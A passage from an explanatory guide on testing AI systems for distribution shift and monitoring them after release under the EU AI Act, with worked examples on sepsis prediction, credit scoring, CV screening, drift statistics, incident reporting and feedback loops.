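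Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and a model can learn those differences instead of signs of disease. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large models that developers use to build diagnostic tools. All ten strongly encoded which hospital an image came from, and tools built on them tended to confuse a cancer with other tissue from the same hospital. A provider can run a similar check by training a simple classifier to predict the hospital from the model's internal features. If the classifier succeeds, those features contain information the model could use as a shortcut, though it may not be using it.

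### Keeping sites, periods and groups out of training

A better test starts with the change that the provider expects, and keeps all data from the far side of that change out of training:

| Test | Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen site | Train on all employers but one, test on that one, and repeat for each | Whether performance carries over to similar employers | Performance at an employer unlike any of them |
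| Later period | Train on data up to a date and test on later data | How fast performance fell in the past | The effect of a new kind of event |
| Unseen group | Leave career changers out of training and test on them | Whether the model copes with people it has no examples of | How the final model, trained on everyone, treats them |
| External validation | An outside team tests the finished system on its own data | Performance in a setting the provider did not choose | Which of several differences caused a drop |
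| Graded corruption | Make the inputs worse in steps | The point at which performance breaks down | Whether real inputs will get worse in that way |
| Simulated scenario | Create a specified change on purpose | The response to that change | Changes that nobody thought of |

For periods, Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, use a grid they call a temporal drift matrix. They train one model on all data up to each period and test every model on every period, always on data that the model has not been trained on. For a CV screener, the grid might contain these invented figures for the share of suitable candidates found:

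| Trained on data up to | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 | Tested on 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 82% | 78% | 71% |
| 2025 | 82% | 81% | 76% |
| 2026 | 81% | 81% | 80% |

In the top row, the 2024 model's score falls by 11 points in two years. Nine of those points reflect an outdated model and two reflect a harder task, because even a model trained on 2026 data finds only 80% of the suitable candidates in 2026. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) expresses this comparison as a ratio of the old model's accuracy to that of a model trained on the target period, which here is 71/80, or 0.89. The provider could retrain to recover the nine points, but would need a better method or better data to recover the other two.

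Koh and colleagues make the same distinction between sites and groups. In one dataset, a model predicted whether pedestrians stopped by New York police were carrying a weapon. It performed much worse for some racial groups and places. Training specifically on those groups and places did not help, so shift was not the cause. They suggest that biased policing may have made the data noisier.

Holzinger and Colletti tested many kinds of network on a century of school portraits, ten years of product reviews and 25 years of scientific abstracts. The models that were most accurate in familiar periods tended to get worse fastest. The researchers also tested networks that other developers had already trained on broad data, changing only a small final stage. These networks started with lower accuracy but declined more slowly. A provider that expects to update its screener only rarely may therefore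 do better with a pre-trained network of this kind.

Changes can also interact. In a satellite-image dataset, Koh and colleagues found differences between regions only when they also tested on later years. A provider that plans to sell its screener to employers in a new country next year should also test it on data from an unseen country in a later year.

### When only the mix of outcomes changes

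In the earlier flu example, positive results became less reliable only because fewer patients were ill. A provider can calculate this effect without new data. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 90% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who do not (its specificity). A hospital where 20% of patients have the disease installs it, and then a second hospital where only 5% do. Per 1,000 patients:

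| | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 180 of 200 | 45 of 50 |
| False alarms | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 180/260 = 69% | 45/140 = 32% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy stays at 90%, but at the second hospital two alarms out of three are false, and staff may start to ignore them. With prevalence p (the share of patients who have the disease), the general formula is:

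share of correct alarms = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

A provider can use the formula to set a boundary for the operating domain. If it wants at least half of all alarms to be correct, the disease must affect at least 10% of patients. To keep the original 69% of alarms correct at the second hospital without missing more cases, the model would need a specificity of about 97.9%, which would cut false alarms from 95 to 20.

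The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. That is reasonable if the second hospital has the same kinds of patients in different proportions. If its patients are older or have other illnesses, only a test there will give the right figures.

### External validation of a sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US software company, sells hospitals a model that scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the EU, software like this would normally be a medical device that needs third-party assessment, which would make it a high-risk AI system. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the first version when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

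The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alarm threshold tested, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while raising alarms in 18% of all hospital stays. About 12% of those alarms were correct.

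Distribution shift explains only part of the difference. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. So both the patients and the definition of a correct answer changed. An outside tester can separate the two effects by also reporting results under the developer's definition.

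Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found an average AUROC of 0.65 across three studies of the first version. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to performance at any particular hospital.

Epic has since released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. For each system, they chose the alarm threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

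| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC (95% interval) | Threshold score | Patients without sepsis wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 (0.85–0.86) | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 (0.90–0.91) | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 (0.92–0.93) | 35 | 4% | 20% |

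The prevalence formula, which assumes that only prevalence differs, would predict a higher share of correct alarms at Michigan than at MetroHealth, because sepsis is more than twice as common there. The actual share is lower because the model wrongly flags 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis. Wong and colleagues suggest that specialised hospitals such as Michigan's have more complex patients, and that sepsis is harder to predict when it develops during a stay.

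The thresholds also differ too much for one setting to suit every site. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. A provider whose product depends on local settings should therefore test the procedure for choosing them as well as the model.

### Credit scores that rank well but mislead

Credit scoring of individuals is a high-risk use under Annex III. Lenders often use a model for years, so researchers test it on borrowers from after the training period. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), a new model still outperformed a standard one on later borrowers, with an AUROC 0.0078 higher. However, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, which lenders also use to set interest rates.

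In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) tested whether credit-risk models still ranked borrowers as well, and still predicted accurate probabilities of default, on later loans. They trained the models on 134,804 loans that the US lender LendingClub made in 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. They set the limits for judging the results in advance, and counted the ranking as stable if AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, fell by less than 0.02. The ranking was stable, but the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted probabilities no longer matched it.

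Raising all the predictions by the same amount on the log-odds scale corrected most of the mismatch. If only the proportion of borrowers who default has changed, the odds of default rise by the same factor for everyone, here about 1.64. A borrower with a predicted risk of 10% would then have a true risk of about 15%. The correction helps explain the mismatch, but a lender could not have applied it in 2013 because it uses the 2016 default rate. A provider can still calculate before release how far off its probabilities would be if defaults rose by half.

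The data cover only loans that the lender granted, so the test provides little evidence about applicants the lender refused, even though a later version of the model might accept some of them.

### Worse inputs and invented scenarios

In a graded corruption test, the tester makes inputs worse in steps and measures performance at each step. Suppose the screener finds 80% of suitable candidates when CVs are scanned at 300 dots per inch, 79% at 200, 74% at 150 and 51% at 100. A single test at 200 would not have revealed the steep drop below 150. With these results, the provider could require at least 150 dots per inch and send poorer scans to a recruiter.

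Missing information is worth testing separately. In the employee-promotion example from AESIA's robustness guide, the system draws on several company databases, and any employee's record may be incomplete. The provider therefore lists employees whose records contain less information than average, so that staff can check them. It could also delete parts of complete records and measure how far each employee falls in the ranking.

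Success in these tests may not carry over to real changes. Koh and colleagues cite research on image models that performed well on artificially corrupted images but not on photographs from a different collection. Providers can easily vary scan resolution in a test, but a new style of CV is harder to simulate because it may change the layout, vocabulary and length all at once.

Simulated scenarios can combine such changes. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements to practical checks. For Article 15, these include exposing the system to extreme loads or unusual cases, and deliberately causing faults. Testers of a CV screener might simulate a factory closure that brings 600 nearly identical CVs to one vacancy.

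Testers can also simulate shifts to find out which ones their test would miss. Shoeibi and colleagues used a fixed rule to change 1.5%, 4.6% or 9.2% of loan outcomes, and their checks responded only to the larger changes. They acknowledge that their reassuring result on ranking therefore does not rule out a subtler change between 2013 and 2016. A provider that reports "no shift found" should state the smallest simulated shift that its test detected.

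### AESIA's test with random words

The same guide contains the random-word test mentioned earlier, for a system that sorts police complaints into true and false. In full, the provider:

1. selects equal numbers of true and false complaints;
2. takes a broad list of general Spanish words;
3. makes new versions of each complaint by randomly changing 5% of its words;
4. compares the system's outputs for the new versions and the originals.

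This measures the system's sensitivity in the everyday sense, meaning how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. If the classification flips often, the provider has found with little effort that the system is unstable. Few flips mean that random changes of this size rarely matter for these complaints, and AESIA warns that such results apply only to the cases tested. The example sets no limit on how many outputs may flip, so the provider has to add one. The provider should also count flips from true to false separately, because the guide treats dismissing a true complaint as the more serious error.

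The test is not an attack because it picks the replacement words at random. If one word in a list of 10,000 makes any complaint look false, and the test replaces ten words in each complaint, the tester would need about 3,000 altered complaints to have a 95% chance of trying that word at least once.

Replacing words at random also doesn't produce a realistic shift. When a new kind of online fraud spreads, many complaints start to use the same new terms and describe a similar new sequence of events. Random replacements change each complaint in unrelated ways and often produce nonsense. They can also introduce a contradiction, such as by changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" in one sentence but not the next, and a good system might be right to react to that. To test how the system handles a new kind of fraud, the provider could leave the most recent type of crime out of the training data and test on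 it.

The guide adds a second check, which compares the system's answers with those of a formula based on word frequencies in known complaints. Agreement would show that the system behaves much like a word counter, but not that either is right about a new kind of complaint, since both depend on the vocabulary of the known ones.

### Whether the remedies beat ordinary training

A provider that finds a weakness can collect broader data, alter the training data artificially, use a training method designed for new conditions, or let the system decline to answer. The usual baseline is ordinary training, which pools all the data and minimises the average error.

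**Broader data** has the best support. Koh and colleagues tested a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs. It scored 49.6% on North American fields when trained on images from Europe, and 63.3% when the training data included some images from North America. They generally kept the amount of training data about the same, so the benefit came from relevance rather than quantity. For a CV screener, a few hundred CVs from each new country may help more than many thousands from existing customers. Once the provider trains on data from a site, it needs a different site to test performance at unseen ones.

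Augmentation, or artificially changing training data, helps most when the changes resemble those the system will meet in use. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that training on artificially blurred images improves results on naturally blurry photographs. They also cite a method that made models more robust on a standard image collection but less robust on satellite images. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues studied 20 networks for tissue images and still found drops in performance after standardising the colours and correcting the networks' internal features for differences between hospitals. Networks with more training data were generally more robust, although they may also have differed in other ways. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB, a benchmark with tissue from 34 medical centres that developers can use to compare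 such networks.

**Training methods designed for new conditions** have a mixed record. Many push the model to ignore differences between the training sites. At the unseen hospital in *WILDS*, ordinary training reached 70.3% accuracy, while three specialized methods reached 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4%. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of ordinary training a persistent puzzle and cites several comparisons with the same outcome.

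The newest large comparison is somewhat more favourable. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. The last column below gives the accuracy of a model trained on the target conditions themselves:

| Task | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the target |
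|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |
| Recognising kitchen activities from video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Diagnosing motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which fits the first row but not the third. Choosing a method is difficult in practice because the best one for kitchen activities came last in diagnosing motor faults, behind ordinary training. A provider should therefore compare any special method with ordinary training on its own unseen sites, and adopt it only if it performs clearly better there.

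These methods can help more with groups that are already in the training data. Koh and colleagues report that, on a dataset of online comments, a method that focuses on the worst-served group raised accuracy for that group from 56% to 70%. That is still far below the 92% average accuracy with ordinary training.

**Abstention** means the system withholds an answer when an input falls outside its domain or its confidence is low. It can prevent some errors but does not improve the model. Epic's second sepsis model has a rule of this kind because its scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period, who made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At Michigan the figure was 30%, so a model that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

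A provider should report how often the system abstains, how accurate it is otherwise, and what happens to the people who get no result. If a screening system withholds scores for 5% of local applicants and 40% of remote ones, remote applicants may wait longer or get less attention. Low confidence may also be an unreliable signal when conditions change, because the model learned its confidence from the old data. Dong and colleagues found that some special methods improved accuracy but made it harder to recognise errors or unfamiliar inputs.

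### Reporting results by site and group

An average error rate can hide sites where the system is useless. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two models. One has a 30% error rate at every site. The other makes no errors at half of the sites but has a 50% error rate at the rest, which may be no better than chance. Ordinary training would select the second model because its average error rate is only 25%. A report should therefore give the result for each site and highlight the worst.

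Each result also needs its sample size and a margin of uncertainty. Suppose the provider of a CV screener decided in advance that the system must find at least 70% of suitable candidates under every condition tested:

| Test condition | Suitable candidates found | Share (95% interval) | At least 70% shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random test set, familiar employers | 400 of 500 | 80% (76–83%) | Yes |
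| Later six months | 228 of 300 | 76% (71–80%) | Yes |
| Unseen employer | 140 of 200 | 70% (63–76%) | No |
| Remote applicants, later six months | 30 of 50 | 60% (46–72%) | No |

The intervals in the last two rows both include 70%, so the system may still be good enough. But the provider has to show that it is, so it needs more data, a better model or a narrower domain. Pooling all four rows would give 76% and hide the problem.

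Like the earlier bounds on failure rates, these intervals assume independent cases. For the unseen hospital in *WILDS*, treating all 85,054 images as independent gives a margin of 0.3 points around the accuracy of 70.3%. But the images came from ten slides, and repeating the training with a different random seed typically changed the accuracy by about six points. Testers should calculate uncertainty across patients, applicants or sites, and repeat the training several times if they want to judge a method rather than one finished model.

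Testers must also state in the report what counts as one case. The sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so they can judge it once per hospital visit or once per score. Wong and colleagues did both and found that the model's AUROC was higher at Emory than in Oregon per visit (0.90 against 0.85), but lower per score over the whole stay (0.76 against 0.79). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticizes the many studies that report only the result per patient. Staff receive alarms throughout a stay, so they need both figures.

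Even when results at a few sites are precise, performance at the next site can be hard to predict. AUROC at the four health systems ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, with a margin of about 0.01 around each value. If these systems were a random sample of similar ones, with normally distributed results, the 95% range for a fifth would run from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. A hospital considering the model therefore needs a test on its own patients, and a provider should not present the four-site average as a forecast for a fifth.

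## Monitoring for change in use and responding to it

Tests before release cannot establish how a system will perform at a new hospital or with next year's job applicants, so the AI Act also requires monitoring after release. Article 72 covers monitoring by the provider, Article 26 monitoring by the deployer, and Article 73 reports of serious incidents.

### Who has to monitor what

Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements (European Commission, *Article 72*, as amended in July 2026). The provider of a CV screener therefore cannot just wait for complaints from applicants, who will rarely find out that the system ranked them too low.

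The provider also needs a written post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation and so has to exist before the system goes on sale. Under the original Act, a legally binding template for the plan was due by February 2026. The amendment replaced that with Commission guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules for Annex III systems start to apply. Providers that want a structure sooner can use AESIA's *Post-market monitoring guideline*, which groups indicators under the AI system, its infrastructure, user actions and security. For a CV screener, the indicators could be the share of suitable candidates found, failed text extractions, how often recruiters overrule the ranking, and near-identical uploads.

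Deployers must also monitor the system, and according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they do so on the basis of the instructions for use. The provider therefore largely determines what an employer looks for. "Tell us if fewer than 20 of the top 50 candidates are worth interviewing" is a more useful instruction than "Watch for unusual results" because it gives a recruiter something to measure. If an employer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used correctly, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use of the system.

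The provider often lacks the data it needs, because the CVs stay with the employer. Article 72 lets the provider use data from deployers but does not list what they must hand over, so the contract should specify this. The provider may not need the CVs themselves, because software at the employer can count the applicants in each category and send only the counts, which are enough for the simplest drift statistics.

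Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise. Six months may be too short for a hiring system, because an employer that assesses new staff after a year may already have deleted the scores it needs to check whether the ranking was right.

Incident reporting starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which do not include the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73. But Section 1 contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Until those rules apply, from December 2027 for hiring systems, the monitoring and reporting duties do not seem to cover any system.

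### When a failure becomes a serious incident

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms listed in Article 3(49). The European Commission's *Article 73* page requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and sets these outer limits:

| Event | Latest time for the report |
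|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms people in several member states. A screener sold across Europe could therefore fall under the two-day limit if it starts to rank older applicants lower.

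Drift is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the harms listed in the Act. Draft Commission guidance counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. If a screener finds 70% of suitable candidates instead of 80%, with equal losses in every group, the provider has a performance problem but probably nothing to report. The same drop may infringe equality law if most of the loss falls on women. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in the definition of a serious incident vague or undefined, which industry has criticised. The Commission published the draft guidance in September 2025 with a reporting template, so providers can already see which facts they would have to collect.

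The reporting deadlines run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. An authority might count from when the employer noticed the incident, so the contract should require the employer to tell the provider about any incident within a day. The first report is allowed to be incomplete.

After an incident, the provider must investigate and correct the fault. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider must tell the authorities first. It should therefore save the model, settings and logs before anyone retrains the model. Switching off the automatic ranking protects applicants in the meantime and leaves the evidence intact.

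### Measuring drift in the inputs

Drift is the usual word for distribution shift that develops during use. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts cases into bins and compares each bin's share now with its share in a reference period:

PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

For applicants' years of experience, the calculation could look like this:

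| Experience | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| 6 to 15 years | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over 15 years | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

In credit scoring, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 conventionally indicates a minor shift and one above 0.25 a large shift. These thresholds don't depend on sample size, although small samples can produce a high PSI by chance. When the underlying distribution hasn't changed, the average PSI is about (number of bins − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the two sample sizes. With ten bins, 10,000 reference CVs and 100 applicants for a vacancy, the average is 0.09, so roughly a third of such vacancies would exceed 0.1 without any real change.

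PSI also does not detect changes in how features combine. For example, half of all applicants might want remote work and half might have a foreign degree, with no relation between the two. If every applicant who wants remote work later has a foreign degree and no other applicant does, both shares are still 50% and the PSI for each feature is zero, although two of the four combinations have disappeared.

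A two-sample test takes the sample size into account. It gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for numerical features, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the example above, 50% of applicants used to have at most five years' experience and now 40% do, a gap of 10 percentage points. Whether this triggers an alarm at the 1% level depends on how many CVs there are:

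| CVs in each sample | Smallest gap that triggers an alarm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 23 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points |
| 100,000 | 0.7 points |

With a significance level alone, a busy job site would get alarms about differences too small to matter, while a small employer could miss a large change. A provider should also set a minimum size of change for an alarm.

The provider can detect changes in combinations of features by training a classifier to distinguish old records from new ones. If the classifier clearly outperforms guessing on records it was not trained on, the two periods differ in some way. In the remote-work example, the classifier would detect the change because it can use both features together.

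### Fifty tests a day

At the 1% significance level, a test raises a false alarm in an average of one in every 100 comparisons where nothing has changed. A provider that tests 50 features every day should therefore expect a false alarm about every two days, or about 180 a year. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%, on any given day and 97% over a week. If the features are related, the expected total is the same, but the alarms tend to come on the same days. Staff who get several false alarms a week will soon stop investigating alarms.

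The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. At 0.02% per feature, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1% a day, or about three or four days a year. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. With 1,000 CVs in each sample, the smallest gap that triggers an alarm rises from 7.3 to 9.6 points.

A provider could instead keep the 1% level but act only when the same feature triggers an alarm two days in a row. If the days are independent, this leaves about two false alarms a year. Waiting for the second alarm delays the response to a real change by at least a day, but that hardly matters when recruiters make decisions over weeks. The provider can also test fewer features, starting with those that affect the ranking most.

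None of this helps with differences that are real but harmless. Sunday's applications may differ from Monday's every week, so they need to be compared with applications from earlier Sundays.

### Input drift and performance

A change in the inputs may leave performance untouched or even improve it. Take the three experience groups again, and assume that the screener judges the most experienced applicants most accurately:

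| | Up to 5 years | 6 to 15 years | Over 15 years | Overall accuracy | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 78% | 80% | 86% | 80.2% | |
| Applicant mix changes | 78% | 80% | 86% | 81.0% | 0.063 |
| Job changes, same mix | 65% | 70% | 75% | 68.5% | 0 |

In the second row, the drift statistic rises and so does accuracy. In the third row, the same kinds of applicants apply, but the employer needs different skills. Accuracy drops by almost 12 points, and no test on the inputs can detect the drop because the inputs have not changed.

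Besides the two changes in the table, AESIA's robustness guide tells providers to monitor "deviation of the model", a systematic error in a model too simple for its task. That error can be present from the first day of use, so a provider should look for it in testing and not expect a drift monitor to find it.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

A provider would prefer to measure errors directly, but true outcomes may arrive late or never. For that case, AESIA's guide names confidence-based performance estimation, without explaining when it works. The method uses the model's own probabilities. If the model gives a CV a 90% probability of being suitable and classifies it as suitable, the decision has a 90% chance of being right:

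| CV | Probability of being suitable | Decision | Chance that the decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Suitable | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | Suitable | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | Suitable | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | Unsuitable | 0.7 |

The average, 75%, is the estimated accuracy. The same numbers can be used to estimate the share of suitable candidates the system accepts, which is 2.3 of an expected 2.6, or 88%. When more borderline CVs arrive, the probabilities move towards 0.5 and the estimated accuracy falls before anyone knows the outcomes.

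All of this depends on calibration. In a calibrated system, 80% of the CVs given an 80% probability of being suitable are suitable. Buscemi and colleagues include calibration in their checks for Article 15. A language model's score of 80 out of 100 cannot be treated as a probability until the provider has compared such scores with outcomes.

Calibration on average is not enough, because it can fail when the mix of applicants changes. Suppose a model estimates 80% for each of a large set of CVs, while the true rate is 82% for local applicants and 62% for remote ones. If 10% of applicants are remote, the average true rate is 80% and the model looks well calibrated. If the remote share rises to half, the average true rate falls to 72%, but the model's estimate stays at 80%.

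The method fails when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. On the later loans that Shoeibi and colleagues studied, a predicted default risk of 10% would correspond to a true risk of about 15%, so the method would estimate that 90% of such approvals were right when about 85% were. Adversarial inputs can mislead it even more, because a network can be highly confident in its wrong answers to them.

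For models that predict a number, AESIA names direct loss estimation, in which a second model learns from past cases how large the first model's errors tend to be. If a rent model is typically wrong by €50 for ordinary flats and €200 for luxury ones, and luxury flats go from 10% to 40% of cases, the expected error rises from €65 to €110. But if all rents go up by a third, the second model still predicts errors of the old size.

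Better software cannot remove this limit. Two labour markets can produce identical CVs, and therefore identical scores, even though different applicants are suitable in each. AESIA's guide repeats a claim that NannyML, an open-source monitoring tool, can "fully" capture the effect of data drift on accuracy. That may hold for changes in the inputs when the model is well calibrated, but it does not hold for changes in what makes a candidate suitable.

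### Outcomes that are late or incomplete

The provider therefore needs at least some true outcomes. It could ask recruiters to judge a random sample of CVs without seeing the scores. If 10% of applicants are suitable, a sample of 1,000 CVs would include about 100 from suitable applicants. Reading the sample would take 50 hours at three minutes per CV. An estimate of 80% from those 100 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the provider could only just detect a drop to 70%.

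Hiring outcomes cost less to collect but cover only the people the employer hired, nearly all of them from the top of the ranking. They can show that the system recommends poor candidates, but to find out whether it overlooks good ones, the employer also has to interview a few randomly chosen applicants from lower in the ranking.

When outcomes take months to arrive, the provider should also group applicants by application date and compare the groups after the same interval, for example nine months after application. New employees who fail often leave early, so after three months the known outcomes for a recent group are mostly failures. Comparing them with last year's complete results would suggest a decline that has not happened.

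### Recognising inputs outside the domain

A drift test compares groups of cases, while an out-of-domain detector checks one input at a time so that the system can withhold a score from a CV it was not built for. Neither can replace the other, because the detector may classify every Portuguese CV as in-domain even if their share rises from 5% to 50%, and a single CV in an unsupported language will barely change a drift statistic based on 10,000 CVs.

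Where the operating domain has clear limits, such as a page count or a list of occupation codes, ordinary rules work best. For less obvious cases, the detector may measure how far an input lies from the training data, compare the answers of several models, or look for low confidence. Confidence is the weakest of these signals. Dong and colleagues found that a more accurate model is not necessarily better at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

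False alarms can outnumber correct ones, as with the detector for hidden text. If 200 of 10,000 CVs lie outside the domain, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces 160 correct flags and 490 false ones.

The share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector flags depends heavily on which inputs the tester chooses. A detector tuned on random text may flag all of it but miss a CV from an occupation that did not exist two years ago. In a more realistic test, the tester leaves one occupation out of the training data, counts how many of its CVs the detector flags, and repeats this for other occupations. The provider should report the worst result as well as the average.

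### Responding to a warning

The plan should assign a response to each kind of warning in advance, because people who have to improvise during a busy recruitment campaign will tend to leave the system running.

| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alert someone | The cause or effect is unclear | Nobody has the time or authority to act |
| Abstain | Individual inputs fall outside the domain | One group of applicants waits longer than others |
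| Hand over to a person | There are few cases, and a person can judge them | The volume exceeds the staff available |
| Fall back to another method | The whole system is unreliable | The other method has the same weakness |
| Withdraw the system | The provider cannot make it compliant | Employers have no replacement ready |
| Retrain | The change is lasting, and reliable new outcomes exist | The new data are too few or biased |

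AESIA's robustness guide describes a system that alerts the people responsible and shuts itself down if they do not react within a period the provider has established as safe. This works for a CV screener, where a day's delay does little harm. For a sepsis alarm, a sudden shutdown could be more dangerous than a somewhat worse model, so the hospital first needs another way to monitor its patients.

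The backups that Article 15(4) mentions help with drift only if they work differently from the model they back up. In AESIA's police-complaints example, the provider runs the software in several data centres so that it stays available if one fails. This does not protect against drift, because every copy of the model makes the same mistake about a new kind of fraud. A backup in which an officer reads the complaint can help.

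Under Article 20, a provider with reason to consider that its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If a monitoring result falls below the provider's own documented threshold, continuing to sell the system is hard to justify.

AESIA's guide warns that retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. A screener retrained mainly on remote applicants may get worse at ranking local ones. One remedy, called replay, mixes earlier examples into the new training data. The provider should test each new version on the old test sets as well as on recent data.

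### Feedback loops

A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. If a system continues to learn after release, Article 15(4) requires its developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence this data, and to mitigate any feedback loops that remain.

In hiring, a loop can grow from a small initial bias. Let 900 conventional applicants and 100 career changers apply, with the same proportion of suitable people in each group. Equal treatment would give career changers about five of the top 50 places, but the screener gives them two:

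| | Conventional applicants | Career changers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 |
| Places in the top 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Found suitable at interview | 24 | 1 |
| Recorded as suitable, as a share of all applicants | 2.7% | 1.0% |

If the provider retrains the model and treats everyone without a successful interview as unsuitable, conventional applicants will appear 2.7 times as likely to be suitable in the data. The next version may give career changers no interview places, which would leave no new evidence to correct it. Monitoring against the same records would not detect this, because the model's predictions match those records more closely after each round of retraining.

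To break the feedback loop, the provider should record applicants who were not interviewed as unknown, not unsuitable. It also needs outcomes that do not depend on the ranking, such as those from interviews with a few randomly chosen applicants.

AESIA's police example has a similar risk. When the system makes an error, officers can record the complaint's true status, and the provider uses these corrections in later updates. But if the system labels a true complaint as false and the police drop the case, they may never discover the error. The corrections would then mostly involve false complaints labelled as true, and each update could make the system more likely to label complaints as false, or leave its worst errors in place. To find these errors, officers would have to investigate a random sample of the complaints the system labels as false.

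It is debatable whether the rule covers a system that the provider retrains by hand twice a year. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which suggests that the rule does not cover manual retraining. AESIA recommends applying the same measures to periodic retraining. This is safer because the feedback loop works the same way, and a screener that gradually excludes a group would have trouble meeting Article 15(1) even if the rule does not apply.

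### When retraining needs a new assessment

A high-risk system must go through conformity assessment again after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose. Drift by itself does not qualify, because the system has not changed, but retraining the system to correct for drift might.

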